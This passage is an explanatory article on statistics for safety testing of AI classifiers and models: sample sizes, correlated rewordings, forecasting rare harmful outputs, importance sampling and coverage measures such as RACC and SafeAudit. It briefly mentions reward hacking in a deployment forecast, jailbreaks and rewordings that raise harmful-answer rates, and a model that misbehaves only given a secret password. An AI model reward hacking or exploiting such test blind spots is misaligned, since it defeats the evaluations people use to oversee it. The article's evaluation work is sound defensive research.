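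But requiring 708 correct results in a row would also fail good classifiers. A classifier that misses 1% of requests in every style would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the team instead tests 181 cases per style and allows up to four misses in each style, that classifier's chance of passing rises to 64%, with the same protection against bad classifiers. This requires a test set of 2,172 cases.

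### Ten versions of the same request

Hard requests take time to write, so testers may write a few and ask a language model to reword them. A classifier that recognises one version of a request will probably recognise the next, so the second result adds less information than the first. Suppose a team writes 30 veiled requests, called seeds, and produces 10 versions of each. If the classifier catches all 300, the formula gives a failure rate below 1%, but that figure is valid only if the results are independent of each other.

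Statisticians describe this overlap with an intra-group correlation, ρ. At 0, two versions of one seed are no more alike in their results than two unrelated requests. At 1, the classifier always gets every version of a seed right or every version wrong. With *n* cases in total and *m* versions of each seed, the test set is worth about this many independent cases:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

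For 30 seeds, 10 versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. A test with no failures then supports an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate, not 1%. The formula describes the precision of an average, so applying it to such a test is only an approximation.

| Test set of 300 requests | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
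|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seeds, 10 versions each | 158 | 55 | 33 |
| 60 seeds, 5 versions each | 214 | 100 | 65 |
| 300 seeds, 1 version each | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Adding more versions of each seed soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.5, even 1,000 versions of each of the 30 seeds would give only about as much information as 60 independent cases. Doubling the number of seeds would help much more.

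The correlation is hardest to estimate when the classifier does well, because a test with no failures contains no information about whether failures cluster. The team could use an estimate from an earlier classifier that made more mistakes or, more cautiously, count each seed as a single case. Thirty seeds without a failure support an upper limit of just under 10% on the failure rate.

Ordinary benchmarks have related cases too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats evaluations of language models as experiments and recommends ways to reduce statistical noise and report precision. One test in Miller's example, MGSM, contains the same school maths problems in several languages, so a model that can't solve a problem in French may well fail it in German for the same reason.

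Still, rewording a request can change the result a lot. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt at trickery. They then estimated how likely several small open models were to answer each version harmfully. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% after a slight change of wording. The 19% is for the version most likely to get a harmful answer out of the 25, so the typical change was smaller. But it suggests that the correlation can be well below 1, and that a few rewordings of each seed are worth including.

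### A fifth of the test set

Commey quotes a split of 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard cases without giving a source or derivation. In a test set of 100, that is only 20 hard cases. Even if a classifier catches all 20, its failure rate on hard cases could still be almost 14%. If the 20 cases cover four styles of disguise, with five requests in each, its failure rate on any one style could be as high as 45%.

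Fixing the share of hard cases in a test set therefore does not guarantee precision. A team that keeps the share at 20% needs 295 cases in total to include 59 hard ones, and 1,495 to include 299. It could learn just as much about the hard cases by testing only those 59 or 299.

Commey suggests a rough guide of 400 to 600 cases per condition to detect a difference of five percentage points in pass rate, with 95% confidence and 80% power. That is about right when the system passes roughly 90% of cases, but it can be far too low for hard cases. The standard calculation gives almost 1,500 hard cases for each version of the classifier to detect a rise in recall from 60% to 65%.

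Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend testing two medical devices on the same patients, so that neither seems better only because it was given easier cases.

Small test sets are enough to catch large changes. In one of Commey's experiments, adding generic instructions to a prompt cut the number of source-citation tests a model passed from 26 out of 30 to 9 out of 30. Chance would hardly ever produce such a drop. A team that reruns a small test set after every change could use a 50/30/20 split to notice sudden breakdowns like this one, but it would need other evidence to claim that the classifier rarely misses hard requests.

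### Failures too rare to sample

A tester would need about three million cases without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Such rates matter for large services. Angell and colleagues point out that if a model receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully, it will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

A company with many users can sample on a large scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers had an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Another model then counted replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Even so, their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%,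 or three in 100,000. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 conversations with no instances.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking, in which a model does what earned high scores in training instead of what the user wants. It was 21 times too low, at 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as how the model's tools behaved. Using more conversations would not have corrected those differences.

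They also compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models misbehaved on them. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, and the simulation 92%. Even a set of hard cases that is good at provoking failures is a poor guide to how common they will be. Overall, however, the simulation predicted rates no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

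In a behavioural evaluation, the tester can also run the same case many times, because a language model's answers vary. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

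Some of those may be mistakes by the judge, which was another language model. If a judge wrongly labelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would flag about 63% of requests after 10,000 answers each, even if every answer were harmless. Small errors by the judge can therefore greatly change the number of requests counted as having at least one harmful answer. The broader finding is still plausible: a single safe answer doesn't show that a model will answer the same request safely every time.

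### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Those small probabilities contain information that a simple count of failures discards. If no query in a test produces a harmful answer, some may still have come much closer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most dangerous queries in a small sample to predict how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger one. Their method has five steps:

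1. Take a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. The researchers call this the elicitation probability.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
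5. Extend the line to the share 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

A simplified example uses two points to define the line. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the single worst has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). A tenfold increase in the number of queries has then cut the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that this pattern continues.

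| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (observed) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (observed) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as floods and record temperatures. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which gives a nearly straight line far enough into the tail. They give an intuitive argument for this assumption and test it on data, but it may not hold for every behaviour.

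The line gives the probability for the worst query. It can also give the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance that at least one answer in the deployment will show the behaviour. This last probability can be high even when each query's is low. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

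### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main tests covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries designed to extract the instructions. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

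Their introduction reports that 86% of forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the wider range of settings, 72% were. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, did worse.

| Forecast | Typical error, line through the highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
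|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | factor of about 50 | factor of about 240 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | factor of about 6 | factor of about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | factor of about 20 | factor of about 330 |

These factors are converted from the paper's average errors, which it gives in powers of ten. The typical error was a factor of 50, yet 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Increasing the sample from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the typical error for the worst query from a factor of about 105 to about 22.

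The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve, so its errors were more often on the safe side. A developer could use it as a warning that a larger test is needed, but a forecast just under the acceptable limit would be weak grounds for release.

Most of these experiments calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes only a single run of the model, but it leaves out every other way to give the same information. In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a telltale keyword, though a keyword can also appear in a harmless answer. The forecasts in that test were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

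Angell and colleagues replaced the shortcut with direct estimates of how likely a harmful answer was. They report that their estimates for some queries accurately predicted the worst-case risk on unseen ones. But they split their 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Almost every original request must therefore have had rewordings in both groups, so the "unseen" queries were mostly near-copies of those used to make the forecast. Forecasting the risk from new topics would be harder.

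Extrapolation fails when the dangerous queries are of a different kind from those in the sample. Suppose one user in 50,000 knows a new jailbreak that works 90% of the time. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no query that uses it. The ten highest scores will then all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted to them will not predict the jump in scores that the jailbreak causes. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

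They also assume that queries in use come from the same source as those in the test. Attackers can break this assumption by changing their approach once they see what works. They tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the sample. They expect the method could extend to billions of queries but had no way to check.

### Sampling failures more often than they occur

Importance sampling takes a different approach. The tester deliberately picks cases that are likely to cause failures, then gives each one less weight to correct for having picked it too often. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the principle as:

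probability of failure = average, over inputs *x* drawn from *q*, of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × failure(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is how often an input occurs in use and *q*(*x*) is how often it occurs in the test. The last term is 1 if the system fails on that input and 0 if it doesn't. The breast-screening design used the same idea, and each healthy woman in the test set represented about 25 in the programme.

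Suppose one message in 10,000 is a harmful request in a certain disguise, and a tester makes such requests half of a 1,000-case test set. Each of these 500 requests gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If the classifier misses 100 of them, the estimated miss rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one miss per 50,000 messages. A random sample would need 1.5 million messages to contain 30 such misses.

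That estimate covers only misses in the chosen disguise. If the other 500 cases are ordinary messages and the classifier gets them all right, its failure rate on such messages could still be as high as 0.6%. So the test measures one rare kind of failure precisely but measures the overall rate very poorly. Importance sampling gives a good estimate of the overall rate only if the tester already knows where nearly all the failures are.

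Wu and Hilton tested whether a program could find those places automatically. In three very small language models, they looked for inputs that would make the model produce a particular word or word fragment next. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

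Two versions of importance sampling outperformed two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal calculations. All four did at least slightly better than a constant guess. The experiment was severely limited, though, because the inputs were strings of independently chosen fragments instead of real sentences, and each "behaviour" was a single fragment. Harmful behaviour usually takes many words or several actions.

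Importance sampling also has to find at least some failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Searching for an input that produces a chosen code is hopeless, although the probability of getting that code is easy to calculate. Searching for failures would be similarly hard if a model misbehaved only when given a secret password.

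In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's method did better on two of the three small models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, one of the older extrapolation methods could do better because it tended to overestimate. Missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm in a safety test, so the extrapolation method might be the better choice even though it is less accurate.

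Later work extended these estimates to larger models. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal calculations to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and reweighted them to estimate how often the original would answer harmfully. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could check this only against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, and they left out requests for which none of those answers were harmful. The evidence therefore supports estimates around one in 10,000 much better than the smallest in the paper, such as five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have.

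*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates failure rates on tests where models already score close to 100%. Its method repeatedly shifts the sampling towards inputs where failures cluster, and the paper reports a standard error of about 1% of the estimate at failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Random sampling would need about 10,000 failures for that precision, which means testing 10 to 100 million cases.

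Another approach breaks one rare event into several less rare ones. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model writes answers of more than 10,000 words, and one prompt in ten produces more than 2,000. The tester makes small changes to those prompts and keeps the new versions that also produce more than 2,000 words. If one in ten of these exceeds 5,000 words, the tester repeats the process with that group. If one in ten of the next group exceeds 10,000, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The tester can estimate this without waiting for a one-in-1,000 event.

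In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study excessively long answers in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. Some estimates took as few as 200 runs. The approach needs a measure of how close each case came to failure, and a safety classifier's numerical score could serve as one. Because the study's prompts came from a mathematical recipe for combining words, not from users, Eshra and colleagues warn against treating their probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

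Importance sampling and splitting both work by causing many failures. This is harmless when the failure is a classifier mislabeling a stored message, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that it could be dangerous when the failures are severe, as they might be for an agent that controls real equipment or accounts. The paper instead uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst case from a small set of tasks, and trains the agent so that those forecasts become more accurate.

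## How can one tell whether the important kinds of hard case are covered?

The formulas for how many cases to test apply only to kinds of case that the tester has already identified. A team can test 59 requests in each of its twelve styles of disguise and learn nothing about a thirteenth. Coverage, the share of the relevant kinds of case that a test set contains, cannot be calculated. The kinds in the set are easy to count, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a classifier or a model can fail.

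Testers measure coverage as a share of something they can count, such as the entries in a list of hazards or the units inside a neural network, or they estimate the number of unseen kinds statistically. All of these figures can look excellent even when the test set is missing a dangerous kind of case. The best evidence for a coverage measure would be that other people later find fewer missed failures when a test set has a higher score.

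### Lists and grids

A hazard taxonomy is a list of kinds of harm, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. To measure coverage, a tester divides the number of categories with at least one test case by the total number of categories. SorryBench, one of two collections of harmful requests used in *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has 44 categories and a little over 400 requests. It covers every category in its own taxonomy, with about 10 requests in each. But a classifier that catches all 10 requests in a category could still miss up to 26% of such requests.

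Most taxonomies sort requests by subject, but difficulty often comes from how a person words them. If all 10 fraud requests in a test set are blunt questions in English, the fraud category counts as covered even though it contains no hard cases.

Combinatorial coverage, a method from software testing, partly solves this problem. The tester lists several factors and counts how many combinations of their values appear in the test set. Suppose a team lists three hazards (weapons, self-harm and fraud), three languages (English, Spanish and Hindi) and three formats (a direct question, a story and a long conversation). The team writes English requests for every hazard in every format, then translates only the direct questions into Spanish and Hindi.

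| What the team counts | Present | Possible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values, such as "Hindi" | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Pairs, such as "Hindi + story" | 23 | 27 | 85% |
| Triples, such as "fraud + Hindi + story" | 15 | 27 | 56% |

The four missing pairs are stories and long conversations in Spanish and Hindi. A tester who checked each list separately would find nothing missing. If the classifier recognises disguised requests only in English, this test set will not show this.

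Covering all the pairs takes only nine well-chosen requests:

| | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Question | Story | Conversation |
| Self-harm | Story | Conversation | Question |
| Fraud | Conversation | Question | Story |

Each format appears once in every row and every column, so the nine requests contain all 27 pairs but only nine of the 27 triples. The reduction in requests is much larger for bigger grids. Six factors with ten values each allow a million full combinations but only 1,500 pairs, and each request contains 15 of those pairs.

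Evidence from ordinary software gives some support for stopping at pairs and triples. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo (2004) studied failure reports from systems such as medical devices and a web browser. Most failures needed only one or two particular values to occur together, and none needed more than six. Language models are less predictable than those programs. Angell and colleagues found that a slight change of wording can greatly raise the risk of a harmful answer. Both wordings would belong in the same cell of any reasonable grid.

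A grid with every cell filled therefore shows only that the team tried each combination, not that the classifier handles it. To show that, the team would need enough requests in each cell to bound the classifier's failure rate there. The grid also includes only the factors that somebody thought of. For example, the one above has no place for a request hidden in an uploaded image.

A team can check its grid against later failures by recording which cells have no test cases, then sorting the misses found over the next six months by cell. If, for example, the empty cells receive 10% of harmful requests but account for 40% of the misses, the gaps in the grid did point to weaknesses. If many of the misses fall in well-tested cells, the grid probably lacks a factor that makes requests hard to detect.

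### Counting the neurons that a test set activates

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that their tests run. This reveals little about a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the small calculating units that make up the network. For each input it produces a number called its activation, and a tester counts the neuron as covered if this number exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test case:

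neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test case / all neurons

Unusual cases could still produce faulty behaviour even after tests have covered every neuron in a network, according to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019). It cites experiments in which just 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%. By contrast, *DeepXplore* reports that a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

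Part of the disagreement may come from the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network of six neurons. For the same input, four of the six count as activated at a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%, but only one does at a threshold of 0.75, so coverage is 17%.

Later measures were more detailed. One divides the range of each neuron's activation into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another measures how surprising each test input is compared with the training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes several of these measures and finds that coverage has a limited correlation with robustness.

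Early studies found that tests with high coverage exposed more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the reason was how researchers made the tests. They searched for small changes to an image that would fool the network, and such a search finds faults whether or not it also activates more neurons. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

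Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the question on a larger scale. They modified two standard methods of attacking image networks so that the altered images would also activate more neurons. They used the modified methods to make 2,095 test sets, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks. Some networks recognised digits or objects, and others chose a steering angle for a car. The researchers looked for links between neuron coverage and three qualities of a test set, with 64 results for each quality.

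| Quality of the test set | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link |
|---|---|---|
| It exposes more faults | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Its images look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| It draws out a balanced range of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising neuron coverage was thus more likely to make a test set worse than to make it clearly better. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using it as a target when generating tests, though they don't call it useless. The "faults" they counted were successful attacks, so the study is weaker evidence about mistakes on ordinary images.

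Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, filled that gap using unaltered images from four collections and five networks. They grouped similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault, because 50 mistakes with the same cause reveal only one weakness. They found no correlation between the number of faults a test set exposed and its neuron coverage, or its score on more detailed successors to that measure.

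The diversity of the images did. To measure it, Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a separate, ready-made network to describe each image as a list of numbers. These lists are the rows of a matrix *V*, and the diversity score is:

geometric diversity = det(*V* × *V*ᵀ)

Here det is the determinant, and the result is the square of the volume that the lists span. The lists for two nearly identical images point in almost the same direction and span almost no volume, so near-copies add little to the score. A tester can calculate the score without running the system under test or knowing the right answers. But the researchers also used image features to group the mistakes, so part of the link between diversity and faults may come from the method itself. A test set can also be very diverse in subject but contain no hard cases.

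Coverage-driven methods are also less effective than gradient-based methods at uncovering faults and at making networks more robust, a result that *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed by repeating an earlier study. Gradient-based methods search for faults directly by calculating which small changes to an input are most likely to fool the network.

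Neuron coverage responds to unusual inputs, including in language models. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that jailbreaks and normal queries activate clearly different sets of neurons. They used this difference to build a detector that distinguished the two with an average accuracy of 93.61%. This helps detect attacks, but it doesn't show that a test set with high neuron coverage contains most kinds of jailbreak.

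### RACC: coverage of safety-related directions

Wei and colleagues argue that most of the activity inside a language model has little to do with safety, so counting every neuron adds noise. Their measure, RACC, looks only at the part of that activity that varies among harmful requests. It has five steps:

1. Choose 100 harmful requests, spread evenly over the hazards of interest. This is the calibration set.
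2. Run them through the model and record its internal activity in four of its middle layers.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, to pick out 64 directions.
4. Run the test set through the model and score each request by how far its activity extends along each direction.
5. Count the directions, or combinations of them, that the test set reaches.

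Some of the directions have a recognisable meaning. In the model Vicuna, the requests that scored highest on one direction were about making weapons at home, and those that scored highest on another were about self-harm. Six criteria then turn the scores into coverage figures.

| Criterion | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Directions on which at least one request scores above 5 |
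| Top-k feature coverage | Directions that are among the two strongest for at least one request |
| Feature intensity coverage | Levels of intensity reached, out of 10 for each direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Groups of similar calibration requests, out of 32, that attract at least one test request |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions on which the same request scores above 2.5 |
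| Cluster boundary coverage | Groups, out of 32, with a test request that is nearest to them but still far from their centre |

The pairwise criterion is combinatorial coverage again, with 2,016 pairs of internal directions in place of hazards and languages.

To test RACC, the researchers took an ordinary set of harmful requests and added equal numbers of four kinds of extra request. A good measure should rise most for successful jailbreaks, less for ordinary new requests, and hardly at all for rewordings or harmless requests. The table gives the average change for three models of about 7 billion parameters each. "RACC" is the average of the six criteria, and "neurons" is the average of five older measures.

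| Requests added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Adding harmless requests raised the older measures the most, which is a serious flaw in a measure of safety testing. RACC largely avoids this flaw. Rewordings still raised RACC's score on ORBench by more than half as much as new requests did, so a team could improve its score somewhat by adding reworded requests to the test set.

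The evidence that RACC rewards jailbreaks is weaker than the averages suggest. For Vicuna on SorryBench, successful jailbreaks and ordinary harmful requests raised the score by the same 7.6%. Wei and colleagues also varied the settings of the three criteria based on individual directions. In their tables for Vicuna, ordinary requests raised these scores more than jailbreaks did in 21 of 24 comparisons, although they write that jailbreaks consistently raised them more. With the fixed thresholds, ordinary requests already scored 99% or 100% on two of the criteria for the model Qwen, so a better test set could score almost no higher on them.

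RACC's score rises when a test set covers more categories of hazard. Among sets of 100 requests, it was 21% higher with five categories than with two, and 52% higher with ten than with two, while the neuron measures barely changed.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues took the calibration set from only two categories. Test sets from the same two categories scored highest. The score was 10% lower when the test set shared one category with the calibration set and 25% lower when it shared none. They see this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts, which is reasonable. But it also means that the choice of calibration set implicitly determines which categories count towards coverage. If the calibration set omits disguised medical requests, a test set full of them may score worse than one that repeats familiar hazards.

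A high score doesn't guarantee that a request is dangerous, either. The request that added the most to pairwise coverage was one most people would call harmless: "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It activated 24 directions at once, and so 276 pairs, presumably because it touches on hacking, privacy and theft.

One experiment comes fairly close to testing whether coverage predicts model failures. The researchers divided a set of attacks, 70% of which had failed, into batches and repeatedly picked the batch that would add most to coverage. After they had picked half the batches using RACC, their selection included about 110 successful attacks from 37 categories, on average, compared with 89 from 33 categories using the neuron measures. This suggests that RACC could help a team decide which attacks to try first. However, all the attacks came from one benchmark,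 and the researchers already knew which had succeeded. They did not compare coverage with model failures discovered after testing.

Like some of the methods for estimating rare failures, RACC needs access to the model's internals. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues say that RACC's usefulness for much larger models is an open question.

### Unsafe cases that a benchmark's rules don't stop

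*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeAudit, an approach for AI agents that use tools such as email and bank accounts. In this approach, coverage depends on what a developer could learn from a benchmark. A new failure counts as covered if rules based on the benchmark's cases also prevent it, and as missed if they don't.

Suppose a user tells an agent to send the quarterly accounts to "the billing head". The address book contains an employee and an outside contractor with that title, and the agent picks the contractor. A rule against emailing unknown people wouldn't prevent this, because both people are in the address book. A rule to ask the user whenever a search returns several matches might. SafeAudit looks for such gaps as follows:

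1. A language model reads each case in the benchmark and writes a specific rule to prevent the failure, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
2. The researchers find the rule that makes the agent behave safely in the most cases, then the rule that fixes the most of what remains, and so on. After they remove duplicates by hand, each environment has between 7 and 20 rules.
3. A language model proposes 25 ways in which a sequence of tool calls could go wrong and turns each into 20 test cases with different users and circumstances, giving 500 cases.
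4. The agent attempts these cases with the benchmark's rules in its instructions, and the researchers introduce the rules one after another. As soon as a judge model labels the agent's behaviour safe, they drop the case.
5. The share of the 500 cases that are still unsafe after the last rule is the uncovered rate.

The main experiment tested three agents in 12 environments from three benchmarks. The uncovered rate ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%. The paper's summary gives a figure of more than 20%, but the rate was below 20% for 17 of the 36 combinations of agent and environment.

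For comparison, Chen and colleagues also generated 500 cases per environment by asking a model for unsafe situations, and another 500 with a method that starts from fixed categories of risk. SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of the 36 combinations. For an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in one email environment, its rate was 56.4%, compared with 31.8% for the simple request and 40.0% for the method based on risk categories.

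The results also depend heavily on the agent, as two environments from the same benchmark show:

| Model behind the agent | Uncovered rate, email | Uncovered rate, health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.4% | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2% | 33.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 11.6% | 17.6% |
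| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 13.4% |

The uncovered rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. On the email benchmark, it fell almost sixfold when the agent changed from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, although the benchmark was no more complete. A capable model can apply a rule sensibly to a situation that the rule doesn't quite describe, so fewer cases get through. A weak agent may also fail to finish a task and so never reach the unsafe step, which might explain why the small Llama model did better than several larger ones. Testers can therefore use the rate to compare two benchmarks fairly only if they use the same agent for both.

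It also doesn't estimate the share of real failures that a benchmark misses. The generating model is instructed to favour failures that simple rules wouldn't block, so the cases are difficult for those rules by design. The cases are also related, with 20 for each of 25 patterns. If results within a pattern had a correlation of 0.5, the 500 cases would give about as much information as 48 independent ones.

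The judge classifies agents' behaviour correctly 91.5% of the time, so an uncovered rate of 6% could include many cases that it mislabelled. With a different judge, the email figure for GPT-4o-mini fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, still well above the 33.6% for cases generated by a simple request.

A test with 25 harmless tasks in each of four environments checked whether the rules merely made agents refuse more. With the rules added, each agent completed one or two fewer tasks out of 25, so the agents were not refusing everything.

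A case can also get past the rules without being new in kind, for instance because the agent ignored a rule that did apply. The researchers therefore sorted the uncovered cases into a grid by how the error entered (five ways, such as ambiguous or outdated information) and when it occurred (four stages, from looking something up to checking the result). They counted a case as new if the benchmark had no case with a similar scenario in the same cell. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases were new by this definition. Language models did the sorting, and finer categories would have made more cases look new.

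The uncovered rate rose as Chen and colleagues generated more cases, then levelled off. The plateau may mean that the generator could no longer produce new kinds of cases, so it doesn't prove that few kinds of failure remain. The researchers also didn't compare their uncovered cases with failures from real use. SafeAudit can give a developer a list of plausible gaps to examine, but its results don't yet show that a lower uncovered rate on a benchmark means fewer failures after release.

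### Good–Turing: how likely is the next failure to be new?

A list of failures also contains information about the kinds that are missing from it. If a team keeps finding failures that it has seen only once, many more kinds probably remain. The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to calculate this in 1953, based on an idea from his wartime colleague Alan Turing:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all failures observed

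Suppose a team has recorded 200 failures of its classifier and sorted them into kinds. Twelve kinds appear only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 12 / 200, or 6%.

This works because the next failure is in much the same position as one removed at random from the 200. The removed failure's kind would be missing from the other 199 only if that failure was one of the 12 whose kind appeared once.

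The remaining 94% measures coverage as a share of failures, not of kinds. The missing 6% could come from one fairly common kind or from a hundred very rare ones, and the formula gives a failure involving a mild insult the same weight as one involving a nerve agent. Because the count of 12 is also subject to chance, the true missing share could plausibly lie between about 3% and 10%.

The numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice help to estimate how many kinds are missing. If 12 kinds appear once and eight appear twice, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives 12² / (2 × 8), or 9 unseen kinds. This is an estimate of the minimum, because the data contain almost no information about very rare kinds.

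Good–Turing assumes that the recorded failures are a random sample from the same source as the next failure. If the 200 failures came from English-speaking testers, the 6% doesn't apply to users who write in Hindi. Duplicates also distort the estimate. Suppose the team rewords each failure once and adds the new versions to the record because they also get past the classifier. Every kind now appears at least twice, so the estimate falls to zero, although the team has learned nothing about other kinds. To avoid this, the team should count each original request only once.

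The result also depends on how finely the team sorts its failures. If it treats poems and song lyrics as separate kinds of disguise, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The team therefore needs to define the kinds before it counts them.

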